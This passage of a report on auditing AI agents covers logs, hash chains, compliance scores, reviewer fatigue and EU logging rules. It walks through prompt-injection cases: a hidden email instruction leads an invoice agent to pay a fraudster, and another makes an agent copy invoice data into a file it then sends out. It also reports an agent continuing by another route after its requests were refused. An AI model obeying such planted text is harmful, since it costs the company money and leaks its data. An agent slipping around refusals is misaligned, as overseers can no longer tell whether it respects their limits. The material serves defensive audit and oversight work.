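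Ordinary logs usually don't contain enough information for an auditor to check a decision. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, point out that traditional logs typically record only the event, such as "payment executed", and don't link it to what the user wanted, who approved it or how authority passed from one agent to another.

### A record of one payment

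This is what the company could have recorded for the €800 payment that went to a fraudster:

| Field | Entry | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Invoice agent, using its own credentials | Nobody can tell the agent's requests from a clerk's |
| Version | Model, instructions and tools in use | The score may describe a model that the vendor has replaced |
| Request | €800 to a stated account, with copies of the email and the mail agent's message | Investigators can't find the hidden instruction |
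| Inputs to the score | 1,393 correct payments and 7 wrong ones, checked against bank statements | Nobody can recompute the score |
| Weights | Each payment counts once, whatever its size or age | The same payments can produce several different scores |
| Score | 0.994 | A calculation error at the time goes unnoticed |
| Uncertainty | Error rate no higher than 0.94%, at 95% confidence | A short record can look as good as a long one |
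| Threshold | 0.99, from 1 − 8/800 | Nobody can tell whether 0.994 was enough |
| Policy version | Version 12, signed by the finance director | An auditor may apply a rule that did not exist yet |
| Decision | Sent to a person, because the account was new | Nobody can tell whether the policy engine followed its rules |
| Delegation chain | Finance director → invoice agent | Nobody can find out who gave the agent its authority |
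| Human decision or override | Finance manager approved after 24 seconds, with the score on her screen | A hurried approval looks like a careful one |

The stranger can use these entries to calculate that (1,393 + 1) / (1,400 + 2) is 0.994 and confirm that this was above the threshold. The policy engine correctly sent the payment to a person. The finance director authorized the agent to pay invoices, and the finance manager authorized this payment.

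The mail agent is not in the delegation chain because it had no authority to pass on. Its message was only a reason for the payment, so it belongs with the request. If the chain listed every agent that contributed to a payment, the mail agent's false message could look like an authorization.

The uncertainty field repeats information that an expert could work out from the inputs, but a manager with 24 seconds can't do that.

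Recording the policy version protects the people involved from being judged under later rules. After the fraud, the company will probably ban payments to accounts missing from its supplier records. An auditor who saw only the new policy would conclude that the finance manager had broken a rule.

Recording the right version is harder when a vendor can change the model without changing the agent's name. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to a digital signature of its current code and model, and checking both whenever the agent does something critical. A replacement model would then have a different signature. But if the model runs on the vendor's servers, the company still depends on the vendor to report the change honestly.

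The agent field is useless if the agent shares an employee's login. The OpenID Foundation (2026) reports that private equity firms have given AI assistants access to email and document systems through employees' logins.

If part of a score comes from an AI model's judgement, an auditor may not be able to reproduce it, because running the model again may give a different answer. The company should therefore store the original answer along with the model's version and instructions. An auditor can then check the score's arithmetic, but would have to assess the model's judgement separately.

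### Records from more than one party

A record that the company writes about its own agent is weaker evidence than one that other parties can confirm. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's design, users, agents and outside services each record what they did. There are four types of record:

- Interaction records cover instructions, answers, approvals and refusals.
- Action records describe what an agent did in another system.
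- Delegation records state who gave authority to whom, for what and until when.
- Authorization transition records show each change in an agent's permissions.

Every record has an identifier for the whole task and a reference to the event that led to the recorded action, so an auditor can work back from a payment to the original instruction. In one of Kühlewind and Birkholz's examples, a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The request passes through the user's own agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent. Without linked records, the user can't tell which agent went wrong or whom to ask for a refund.

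The outside service records the request as it arrived, regardless of what the agent reports. For the invoice agent, that service is the bank. If the agent logged a payment of €80 and the bank recorded €800, the auditor would see the difference by comparing the two records.

Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample records include the agent's permissions and their expiry time, but no trust score, threshold or policy version. A company that bases decisions on a score would have to add these fields.

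The design is an early draft by two people, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body for the internet, which has not endorsed it. The IETF declined a request for a session on the subject in July, according to the history of Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026). It later held one in San Francisco, which Flanagan (2026) discusses in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*

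### How a hash chain reveals changes

The company's staff could alter a record after a loss, for example by lowering the recorded threshold to make an approval look reasonable. A hash chain makes such changes detectable.

A hash is a short value that a computer calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing the data almost certainly changes the hash. In a chain, the calculation for each new entry also includes the previous entry's hash, so each hash depends on all earlier entries.

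A toy version is simple enough to check with a calculator. Start from zero. For each payment, multiply the previous hash by 37, add the amount and keep the remainder after dividing by 997. Suppose the log has three payments, and someone later changes the second from €800 to €80:

| Entry | Original amount | Original hash | Altered amount | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €200 | 200 | €200 | 200 |
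| 2 | €800 | 224 | €80 | 501 |
| 3 | €150 | 462 | €150 | 741 |

An auditor would check the log like this:

1. Recalculate the hash of each entry from its contents and the previous hash.
2. Compare each result with the hash stored in the log. If the insider changed only the amount, the second entry should have a hash of 501 but still has 224.
3. Compare the last hash with a copy held outside the company. If the insider also recalculated the later hashes, the log is consistent again, but it ends in 741 and the outside copy is 462.

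The auditor couldn't detect the more careful forgery without the outside copy. The company could send its latest hash to its external auditor every evening. An insider could then make undetected changes only to entries added since the company last sent a hash.

In the toy version, an insider could also change another amount until the last hash was 462 again. Real systems prevent this by using functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has published a practical way to find a second record with the same hash. They also hash the whole record, not just the amount.

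A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it. If the log had said €80 from the beginning, its hashes would be 200, 501 and 741, and every check would pass. Likewise, the log of the €800 payment would preserve the mail agent's false message that someone had checked the account.

The chain doesn't reveal missing entries either. If nobody had logged the second payment, the hashes would be 200 and 571, which is also a valid chain. The auditor can find missing payments by comparing the log with the bank statement, but a refused payment never reaches the bank. To cover refusals, the enforcement point can number every request as it arrives, so a missing record leaves a gap in the numbering. This works only if the enforcement point is reliable.

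Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest registering important records with an independent log that nobody can rewrite and that shows every auditor the same history. The log issues a receipt proving that a record existed in that form when someone registered it. They combine the log with attestation, which is evidence about the software that produced the record. They acknowledge that neither method helps if an outside service refuses to record what happened or if all the operators collude to deceive the auditor.

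### From a log to a compliance score

Once the company has a reliable log, software can check it against the company's rules. *Compliance as a Trust Metric* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2026) describes the Automated Compliance Engine (ACE), which does this and turns the violations it finds into a trust score.

Each rule has a trigger, a constraint and a criticality between 0 and 1. A rule for the invoice agent might look like this:

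if the agent pays an account for a supplier, then that account is in the supplier's records (criticality 0.9)

The rule states what must be true whenever a payment happens, rather than granting permission to pay, so ACE can apply it to a log afterwards.

ACE compares each log entry with a database of facts, each with a start and end date. The auditor needs these dates to know which accounts were in the supplier's records on the day of the payment, rather than now. ACE reports a violation if it can prove the trigger but can't prove the constraint. A payment to an honest supplier's new account therefore counts as a violation if nobody has entered that account.

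For each rule that an agent breaks in a given period, such as a month, ACE measures:

- volume, the number of records affected
- duration, the time between the first violation and the last
- breadth, the number of different data fields involved

It converts each measurement M into a value between 0 and 1, where α sets how quickly the value rises:

S = 1 − e^(−M/α)

The magnitude of the violation is a weighted geometric mean of the three values, with weights that add up to 1:

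magnitude = S_volume^w₁ × S_duration^w₂ × S_breadth^w₃

ACE multiplies this by the rule's criticality and adds up the results for all broken rules. The sum is the severity for the period. The agent's total penalty and final score are then

penalty = (previous penalty × e^(−λ)) + severity

score = 1 − tanh(penalty)

where λ sets how quickly old violations fade, and tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. An agent with no violations scores 1.

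Wu and Konstantinidis tested ACE on artificial hospital logs of 5,000 to 500,000 entries, 5% of which broke one of five rules based on European and US privacy law. ACE found every violation. The test program had created the violations from the same rules that ACE was checking, so the result confirms that the software works as designed, but not that it would find every violation in real logs, which have missing and inconsistent entries.

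They also compared scores for a doctor in four invented situations:

| Situation | ACE score | Share of log entries without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Opened one patient's record without permission | 0.553 | 0.99 |
| Opened 50 patients' records without permission | 0.364 | 0.50 |
| Missed a legal deadline for erasing data | 0.478 | 0.98 |
| Opened one record without permission on 25 days in a row | 0.420 | 0.75 |

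The missed deadline looks almost harmless under the simple share, while ACE accounts for its importance. A pass-or-fail check would give all four situations the same result. However, the order of ACE's scores depends on its settings, and Wu and Konstantinidis note that an organisation could change them to make the missed deadline the worst case.

The formulas have some odd effects. The penalty for opening 50 records, calculated from the scores, was only 56% higher than the penalty for opening one. If an agent with a clean history breaks only one rule, with a criticality of 0.8, its score can't fall below 0.336 in that period, however many times it breaks that rule. An agent that has already broken the rule many times therefore loses little of its score by breaking it again.

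A single violation, by contrast, receives no penalty. The time between the first and last violation is zero, so the duration value is zero, and multiplying by it makes the whole penalty zero. Wu and Konstantinidis seem to avoid this in their first example by counting one violation as lasting a day. Without that adjustment, the invoice agent could send €800 to a fraudster and keep a perfect score. A larger payment would not lower the score either, because none of the three measurements includes the amount of money.

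An agent's score recovers only as time passes without violations, so an idle agent's score rises, whereas it would fall under Huang and colleagues' decay formula.

The list of violations is more useful to an auditor than the score, because the auditor can trace each violation to a log entry and a written rule. The translation of each rule into logic still needs checking, since a mistranslated rule would produce the same error in every audit. Wu and Konstantinidis use an AI model to help with this translation, but say that experts have to do much of the work for complex legal texts.

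### Continuous assurance

An annual audit may find a broken control only after an AI agent has made thousands of payments. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, argue that auditors can't keep up with AI agents, which may exist only briefly, change often and create copies of themselves. They propose using software to continuously update assurance, the evidence that an organisation's controls work. Cybersecurity teams already do this by continuously comparing data from their systems with risk limits.

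The signal goes from a legal or internal requirement to a specific claim, then to the relevant risk and policy, the control that enforces the policy, evidence that the control works, and an audit. The findings go back to the people who govern the system. For the invoice agent, the claim might be that no payment goes to an unknown account without a person's approval. As evidence, software could send the policy engine a harmless test request every hour and check that the engine refers it to a person. If the engine approved the request by itself, the claim would fail within the hour.

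TAIP reduces each piece of evidence to success or failure and combines the results for each claim, system and organisation. This avoids arbitrary weights but discards the differences in severity that Wu and Konstantinidis want to measure. If a system can pass when most of its checks succeed, it can pass despite a critical failure, as it could with an average score.

Lupo and colleagues compared 13 existing audit frameworks and found that they relied on documents and lacked the automation needed for continuous monitoring. They rated TAIP as ready for continuous monitoring, but they based the benchmark on the same model of assurance as TAIP. They also applied TAIP to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, using Australian government guidelines. This example shows how to use the method but doesn't establish whether it prevents failures.

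The hourly test would have passed on the day of the €800 fraud, because the policy engine sent the payment to a person. The weak control was the review by a finance manager, who had 24 seconds to decide. A company can test that control too, by planting errors as Weber and Taneja recommend. The company also has to keep the history of the signal, since an auditor who sees only today's result can't tell whether the control worked last March.

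### What laws and standards require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the systems in use. It specifies what the logs must contain only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that put high-risk systems on the market, to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

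These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For high-risk AI inside other products, they will start on 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

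An agent that pays suppliers is probably not high-risk under the Act. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the areas covered. The logging rules would probably apply if the company used an agent to rank job applicants. Ordinary accounting law is more relevant to invoices, and it often requires companies to keep payment records for years.

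Even where the six-month minimum applies, it may be too short. If the real supplier doesn't complain until the seventh month, a company that kept its records for only six months will have deleted the evidence.

| Source | Who it concerns | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | Automatic logging, and keeping logs for at least six months | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
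| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Keeping logs for at least six months | Same dates |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that adopt it | A system for managing AI, including event logs | Voluntary |
| NIST concept paper | Companies that use agents | Questions about logging and authorization | Draft, not binding |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of frontier AI models | Annual independent audits | Audits start in 2028 |

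A company could satisfy all of these logging rules without a trust score, by using fixed permissions and keeping a good record of each decision. But if it does use a score, the score is part of the reason for a decision, and an auditor can't explain that decision from a log that leaves the score out.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Its controls include keeping event logs at least while an AI system is in use, although an organisation can leave out a control if it justifies doing so. The auditor certifies the organisation's management system, so a certificate doesn't show that a particular payment was properly authorised.

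In their concept paper for NIST, Booth and colleagues ask how agents can log their actions and intentions so that others can verify the log and nobody can secretly alter it. They also ask how to link an agent's action to a person's authorization so that neither can later be denied, a property called non-repudiation. A hash chain helps with the first question, but it can't verify an intention, because an agent can log a reason that had no influence on what it did.

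The comment period ended on 2 April. NIST has since published two posts on agent identity. In the first, NIST said it also planned formal publications. The second is Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Neither the concept paper nor the posts create legal duties.

The Illinois law applies to companies that develop the most advanced models, not to businesses that use agents to pay invoices. An audit of a developer may give those businesses some confidence in its model, but they need their own records to show what permissions they gave their agents and whether anyone checked a new bank account.

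### The cost of recording everything

An auditor would like the company to keep every email, instruction and message between agents. In the €800 case, the original email is the only direct evidence of the hidden instruction. But an archive of all these records would also contain bank details, confidential contracts and perhaps an invoice for an employee's medical treatment.

Records of what agents do can reveal more about a user than ordinary logs. In Flanagan's example, an ordinary log shows that someone visited several airline websites, while an agent's record shows that they asked for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The identifiers that let an auditor follow a task across several services could also let those services build a profile of the user.

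Outsiders often need less information than the auditor. Flanagan points out that a service can check an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. A supplier therefore doesn't need the finance manager's name, but the company's own record needs to include it. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service, or encrypting identifiers so that only a particular auditor can read them.

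They also suggest sending only a hash of sensitive content to a shared log and keeping the content elsewhere. A plain hash gives little protection to data that is easy to guess. For example, an amount up to €10,000 has only a million possible values in cents, so a computer can hash them all almost instantly and find the match. The company should attach a long random number to the data before hashing it and keep that number secret. Even then, the log entry reveals that something happened at a certain time.

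Logs can be a security risk. NIST warns that companies often leave passwords and access keys unprotected in them. Anyone who steals such a log may be able to act as the agent, so the software should remove credentials before it writes an entry.

Storage costs little for the invoice agent, but it can be a major cost for a large company. If a company's agents make 10 million tool calls a day and it stores 80 kilobytes of text for each, it will collect 800 gigabytes a day. On a single computer, ACE processed about 75 entries per second in its largest tests, so checking one day's log would take about 37 hours. Wu and Konstantinidis suggest checking independent entries in parallel, which would shorten that time.

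The company can limit these costs by keeping full records of payments and other actions that are hard to undo, and only short records of routine steps such as looking up an invoice number. But a routine step may turn out to matter later. The mail agent's reading of the fraudulent email would have looked routine, so the company should keep the full text of outside messages at least until it has confirmed any resulting payments.

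Deleting personal data can also conflict with keeping records auditable, because removing data from a hash chain breaks the chain. The company can instead store the data separately and put only a hash of the data and a random number in the chain. If it later deletes the data and the random number, an auditor can still verify that nobody has changed the remaining entries. But if the deleted data included inputs to the score, the auditor can no longer recompute the score. The company should therefore store names and invoice texts separately from the counts of correct and wrong payments, which it can keep for much longer without identifying anyone.

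## Why organisations find this hard to do

The company with the invoice agent has an unusually easy job. Its agent has its own credentials, and most wrong payments eventually come to light. A larger organisation may have hundreds of agents, some built into software it bought for another purpose, and may never learn whether much of their work was right.

### Agents that nobody has listed

A company can't score an agent it doesn't know about. The best evidence on this problem comes from government auditors, who inspect records instead of asking people for their impressions, though they looked at all uses of AI, not only agents. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the US tax agency by the Government Accountability Office, examined an inventory that listed 126 uses of AI in June 2025 and found faults in 62 entries. Several tools for building criminal cases were missing, and a tool for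 spotting insider threats was added more than two years after work on it began.

Bought-in software caused many of the gaps. Tax officials told GAO they hadn't known that ID.me, a contractor that verifies taxpayers' identities, was using AI. A procurement official said the agency had not yet examined thousands of contract documents.

*Internal controls and governance 2026* (Audit Office of NSW, 2026) covers ten agencies in New South Wales, Australia, with high or promising AI use. All ten kept a register of AI systems, but four listed only the systems they had formally assessed. Only one had considered the specific risks of AI in its procurement rules.

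Surveys of businesses suggest similar problems. The main surveys are the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), DigiCert (2026), Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) and a poll by the professional association ISACA (2026).

| Survey | Who is behind it | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | Industry association; Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write it | 228 IT and security professionals | What identity do agents act under? (answers overlap) | 43% shared service accounts, 31% employees' identities |
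| Cloud Security Alliance | As above | As above | Can you clearly tell agents' actions from people's? | 68% cannot |
| DigiCert | Sells digital certificates | 1,001 IT and security decision makers in the US, UK and Australia | Do your agents have unique identities? | About 40% have given them to at least some agents |
| Okta | Sells identity software | Over 300 security executives | Do you know where your agents are and what they can access? | Fewer than half can confidently say so |
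| ISACA | Sells training and professional certificates | Over 3,400 audit, governance and security staff | How quickly could you halt an AI system after a security incident? | 56% do not know |

Most of these sponsors sell a remedy for the problem they measured. The answers also depend on who replied, since an auditor who doesn't know how to halt a system may have a colleague who does. Respondents' confidence can also be misleading. Delinea, which also sells access management, found in its *2026 Identity Security Report* (2026) that 82% of organisations were very confident that they could find the software identities with access to their live systems, but fewer than a third checked in real time. The audits make it likely that the problem is common, but no single percentage in the table is very reliable.

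Shared credentials hide an agent and can also distort its score. Suppose an invoice agent has made 1,400 payments, 7 of them wrong, under the same login as a clerk who has made 1,400 payments with 1 mistake. The log combines these into 2,800 payments with 8 mistakes. The beta formula then gives a payment limit of about €2,490, but the agent's own record supports only about €1,400. If the agent misbehaves, cutting off the login also stops the clerk.

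Searching its contracts for mentions of AI and requiring vendors to disclose it would help a company find the missing agents. It can find others by having the enforcement point block requests from any identity that isn't on the inventory, because someone will soon complain if a blocked agent was doing useful work. Blocking requests this way doesn't reveal agents that use an employee's login or act entirely inside a vendor's system.

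### Ten harmful requests in 10,000

Suppose a larger company has found all its agents. They make 10,000 requests a day, 10 of them harmful. A score flags 95% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless | 199.8 | 9,790.2 | 9,990 |
| Total | 209.3 | 9,790.7 | 10,000 |

Only 9.5 of about 209 flagged requests, or 4.5%, are harmful. The score is quite accurate by ordinary standards, but harmless requests outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them fills the reviewers' queue.

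Catching more of the harmful requests would barely change the share of flags that are correct. Even if the score flagged all ten, that share would be 4.8%. Halving the false alarms, from 2% of harmless requests to 1%, would raise it to 8.7%.

A flag that is usually wrong can still be useful. The probability that a payment is harmful rises from 0.1% to 4.5% once it is flagged. If a check costs €8 of staff time, checking a flagged payment is worthwhile when the payment is above about €176, assuming that the reviewer recognises every harmful payment.

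Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a real system. Auto mode is an automated check that replaces most approval prompts in the company's coding agent. It judges individual actions, not an agent's record, but rare harm affects it in the same way. A quick filter examines each action and errs towards blocking, and a slower check then reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and missed dangers on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. With the example's 10 harmful requests a day, those error rates would give:

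| | False alarms | Missed dangers | Flags per day | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 858 | 1.1% |
| Filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 48 | 17% |

Each day, the slower check removes about 810 flags but misses about one more harmful request. At €8 per review, checking those flags would cost nearly €6,500, so dropping the slower check makes sense only if a harmful request typically costs more than about €6,200 and reviewers would notice it among 858 flags.

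### Reviewers who approve almost everything

Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous commands in permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they thought was a coding study, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

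Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care. Still, the decline within sessions is hard to dismiss. If the larger company's reviewers caught 13.6% of harmful requests, they would stop about 1.3 of the 9.5 they see each day, and an €8 check would be worthwhile only for payments above about €1,300.

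Better information helps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions proposed by an agent. In one scenario, a user tells the agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A hidden instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

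| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last version's advantage over the full log could be due to chance. One person would need just under two hours to review 209 flags at 33 seconds each, about an hour more than with the short description. The extra hour is modest given that reviewers would stop many more harmful requests, even though they would also refuse more harmless ones.

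Half of the requests in this study were unsafe, but only about one in 22 flagged requests at the company would be unsafe. Reviewers who rarely find anything wrong will probably look less carefully than the study's volunteers did.

Reviewers of real software seem to change in this way. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over roughly the same period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, but they did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code. If the code improved, more approvals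 and fewer comments could be reasonable.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates how sending a reviewer too many requests can let dangerous actions through. One version assumes that the reviewer judges the first 25 requests perfectly, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. In that version, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent every action, and 42% got through when the reviewer was sent 64% of actions. Under the same assumptions, one reviewer handling the 209 flags would stop about 3.5 of the 9.5 harmful requests, and four reviewers sharing them would stop about 8. These figures depend entirely on the assumed decline, which Turan did not fit to real people.

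Overloaded users also stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompts did not make clear what a command would do. Some reports had both problems.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that companies check whether reviewers are still paying attention by tracking whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. It also recommends moving people between tasks and having them regularly do the work without AI. These measures seem sensible, but there is better support for sending reviewers fewer requests and giving them more of the relevant facts.

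### Failures nobody noticed

A mistake lowers an agent's score only after someone discovers it. Suppose the invoice agent's 7 known mistakes are half the real total. With 14 mistakes in 1,400 payments, the beta formula would support a limit of about €750 instead of €1,400. The company would have no sign that its limit was too high, because undiscovered mistakes count as successes.

Even routine checks on human spending often come late. The Audit Office of New South Wales found that staff finished checking almost 21% of government purchasing-card transactions a month or more after the purchase. It also found personal purchases that managers had approved as official. A score that treated every approved purchase as correct would have wrongly counted these in the buyer's favour.

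*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval of an agent's requests may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working. A company shouldn't count an approval as a success until it has checked the result.

The 17% miss rate for auto mode also depends on what people noticed, because Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The rate might be higher for dangerous actions that nobody noticed, since those may be harder for software to recognise too.

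Refusals also leave a gap in the evidence, because when the enforcement point blocks a payment, the company may never find out whether it was fraudulent. If a score causes one supplier's invoices to be wrongly refused, the company won't learn of the mistake unless someone investigates.

Checking a random sample of unflagged requests gives an unbiased estimate, but takes a long time when harm is rare. In the 10,000-request example, the score misses one harmful request every two days. Someone who thoroughly checked 100 unflagged requests a day would find a harmful one about every 196 days. Planting known bad requests, as Weber and Taneja recommend for testing reviewers, gives faster results, but it measures only the kinds of failure somebody thought to plant.

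### Teams that want different thresholds

Often nobody is clearly responsible for the decision. When the Cloud Security Alliance asked who leads on agents' identity and access, 28% of respondents named security, 21% development, 19% IT and 9% the identity team. Compare the Cloud reports that 20% of the 681 European respondents in ISACA's poll could not say who would be accountable if an AI system caused harm.

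Teams can disagree about a threshold even when they all use the expected-loss rule correctly. For the invoice agent with 1,400 payments, the disagreement might look like this:

| Team | Assumption | Largest automatic payment |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | The average error rate, 0.57%, and a loss equal to the payment | about €1,400 |
| Legal | The same, plus €500 in dispute costs for each wrong payment | about €900 |
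| Security | The cautious error rate, 0.94%, and no dispute costs | about €850 |
| Risk | The cautious error rate, plus the dispute costs | about €350 |

The most powerful team will probably win if the teams argue only about the limit. If each has to state its error rate and costs, they can check whether disputes really cost €500. The finance director can then choose a limit and record the reasons.

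Judgements about single actions can differ just as much. Turan had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label the same 125 actions. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 safe and the cautious one 45. Human teams might agree more or less than this.

The accounts department gains from automation, so it should not calculate the score or decide which payments count as correct. Internal audit could check a sample instead. Self-assessment can also leave weak records. The Audit Office of NSW examined the cybersecurity assessments of ten New South Wales agencies. Nine had kept evidence for their ratings, but four of those nine could not fully support the ratings that the auditors sampled.

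### Scores from a vendor

A vendor might supply its own score for the invoice agent, say 92 out of 100. Without knowing the method, the company can't tell whether the 92 comes from tests or live payments, or whether it applies to the current model. Vendors have good reason to keep the method secret, since an attacker who knows the formula can work out how to stay above a threshold. But secrecy also makes it harder for the company to spot an inflated score.

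Little published work examines vendors' trust scores directly. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) covers a related topic, how five commercial agents handle permissions. It concludes that the agents burden users with approvals, give them little insight into or control over how permissions are enforced, or both. Often the only alternative to approving each action is to let another AI model approve it.

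Vendors can disclose some information without revealing everything. Anthropic publishes auto mode's error rates and lets users print its default rules. A buyer could ask for a contract that discloses the score's error rates, defines the score, and requires notice before the vendor changes the model or the formula. The buyer can also test a score whose formula is secret by recording the score with each payment and later comparing it with the outcome.

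Scores on different scales are also hard to compare. The Audit Office of NSW reports that 33 agencies listed 128 significant, high or extreme cybersecurity risks, but that agencies define these categories differently. The total therefore combines ratings that don't mean the same thing. A company with several vendors could avoid this problem by converting each score into an expected loss in euros per week, but it would first need outcome data for each product.

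### Delay and wrongly stopped work

Every check takes time, and an agent may need hundreds of checks to finish a task. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that auto mode may slightly increase cost and delay. Auto mode limits the increase by letting the agent read files and edit the current project without a check, and by running a slower check only on actions that a quick filter flags.

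Suppose the quick filter takes 0.2 seconds per request and the slower check takes 5. Running the slower check on all 10,000 daily requests would add nearly 14 hours of waiting across the company's agents. Running the quick filter on every request, and the slower check only on the 858 it flags, would add less than two hours.

False alarms also accumulate over a long task. At a rate of 0.4% per action, a task with 200 checked actions has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, if the alarms are independent. A system that cancelled the task after any alarm would needlessly cancel more than half of such tasks. Auto mode blocks only the action and tells the agent to look for a safer way. After blocking three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it asks a person.

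This keeps work moving but also gives an agent more chances to get around a correct refusal. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then continued by another route. The practitioner could not tell whether the agent was still respecting the boundary.

A payment usually has no safer alternative, so the company has to hold it until someone decides. If a supplier offers a 2% discount for prompt payment, missing the deadline on a €640 invoice costs €12.80, more than the €8 it costs to have a clerk check it. Reviewers should therefore see flagged invoices ordered by deadline as well as risk.

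### An order for introducing scores

A company can start before it has solved all these problems. The order below begins with the measures that work without a score, and each of these also provides something the score will need.

| Step | What it provides | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory | A list of agents, their owners and the vendors behind them | Audits show that lists are incomplete, but not how much harm a complete list prevents |
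| 2. Separate identities | A record that belongs to one agent | NIST recommends them; the benefit for attribution follows from how logs work |
| 3. Fixed limits | Protection that does not depend on past behaviour | Benchmark tests show large reductions in successful attacks |
| 4. Logging | Outcomes and the circumstances behind them | Investigations have relied on logs; their effect on losses is unmeasured |
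| 5. Scores run without effect | The score's error rates on the company's own work | Judgement, based on ordinary statistics |
| 6. Scores that can only restrict | Extra checks on requests that the rules permit | Mostly judgement; tests of automated checks give indirect support |

The evidence is strongest for fixed limits, although the attackers in Suresh and Gao's tests of AGENTCAP did not adapt to the defence. This order of adoption is a judgement, because nobody has compared it with another.

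Joint guidance from CISA and its partner agencies supports parts of this approach. According to TechInformed, it recommends lists of approved tools, monitoring of all agent operations, and logs of changes to identities and privileges. Such logs need the privacy protections described earlier.

The company can move on before the inventory is complete. The US tax agency was still finding missing entries almost three years after its first list. An agent that can move money should get its own identity and a fixed payment limit as soon as someone finds it.

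In the fifth step, the software calculates a score for each request and records what it would have decided, but the company still applies its existing rules. This is like NIST's tuning period, except that a bad threshold can't yet block anyone's work. The company can also see what happens to requests that the software would have refused. Before relying on the results, the company should thoroughly check all flagged requests and a sample of the others.

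This step can take a long time when failures are rare. To estimate a catch rate of about 95% to within five percentage points, the company needs roughly 73 known failures. At an error rate of 0.5%, the invoice agent would have to make about 14,600 payments to produce them, and a change of model along the way could make the earlier failures irrelevant. Old invoices and planted frauds can supply more cases, though they raise the usual doubts about whether test results hold in real use.

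When the company starts using the score in decisions, it should use it only to send permitted requests to a person or to lower an agent's limit. It should begin with a threshold that produces no more flags than its reviewers can examine properly, and keep planting bad requests to check that the reviewers catch them. If the score flags hardly any harmful requests in the trial that the fixed limits would have let through, the company should leave the score switched off.
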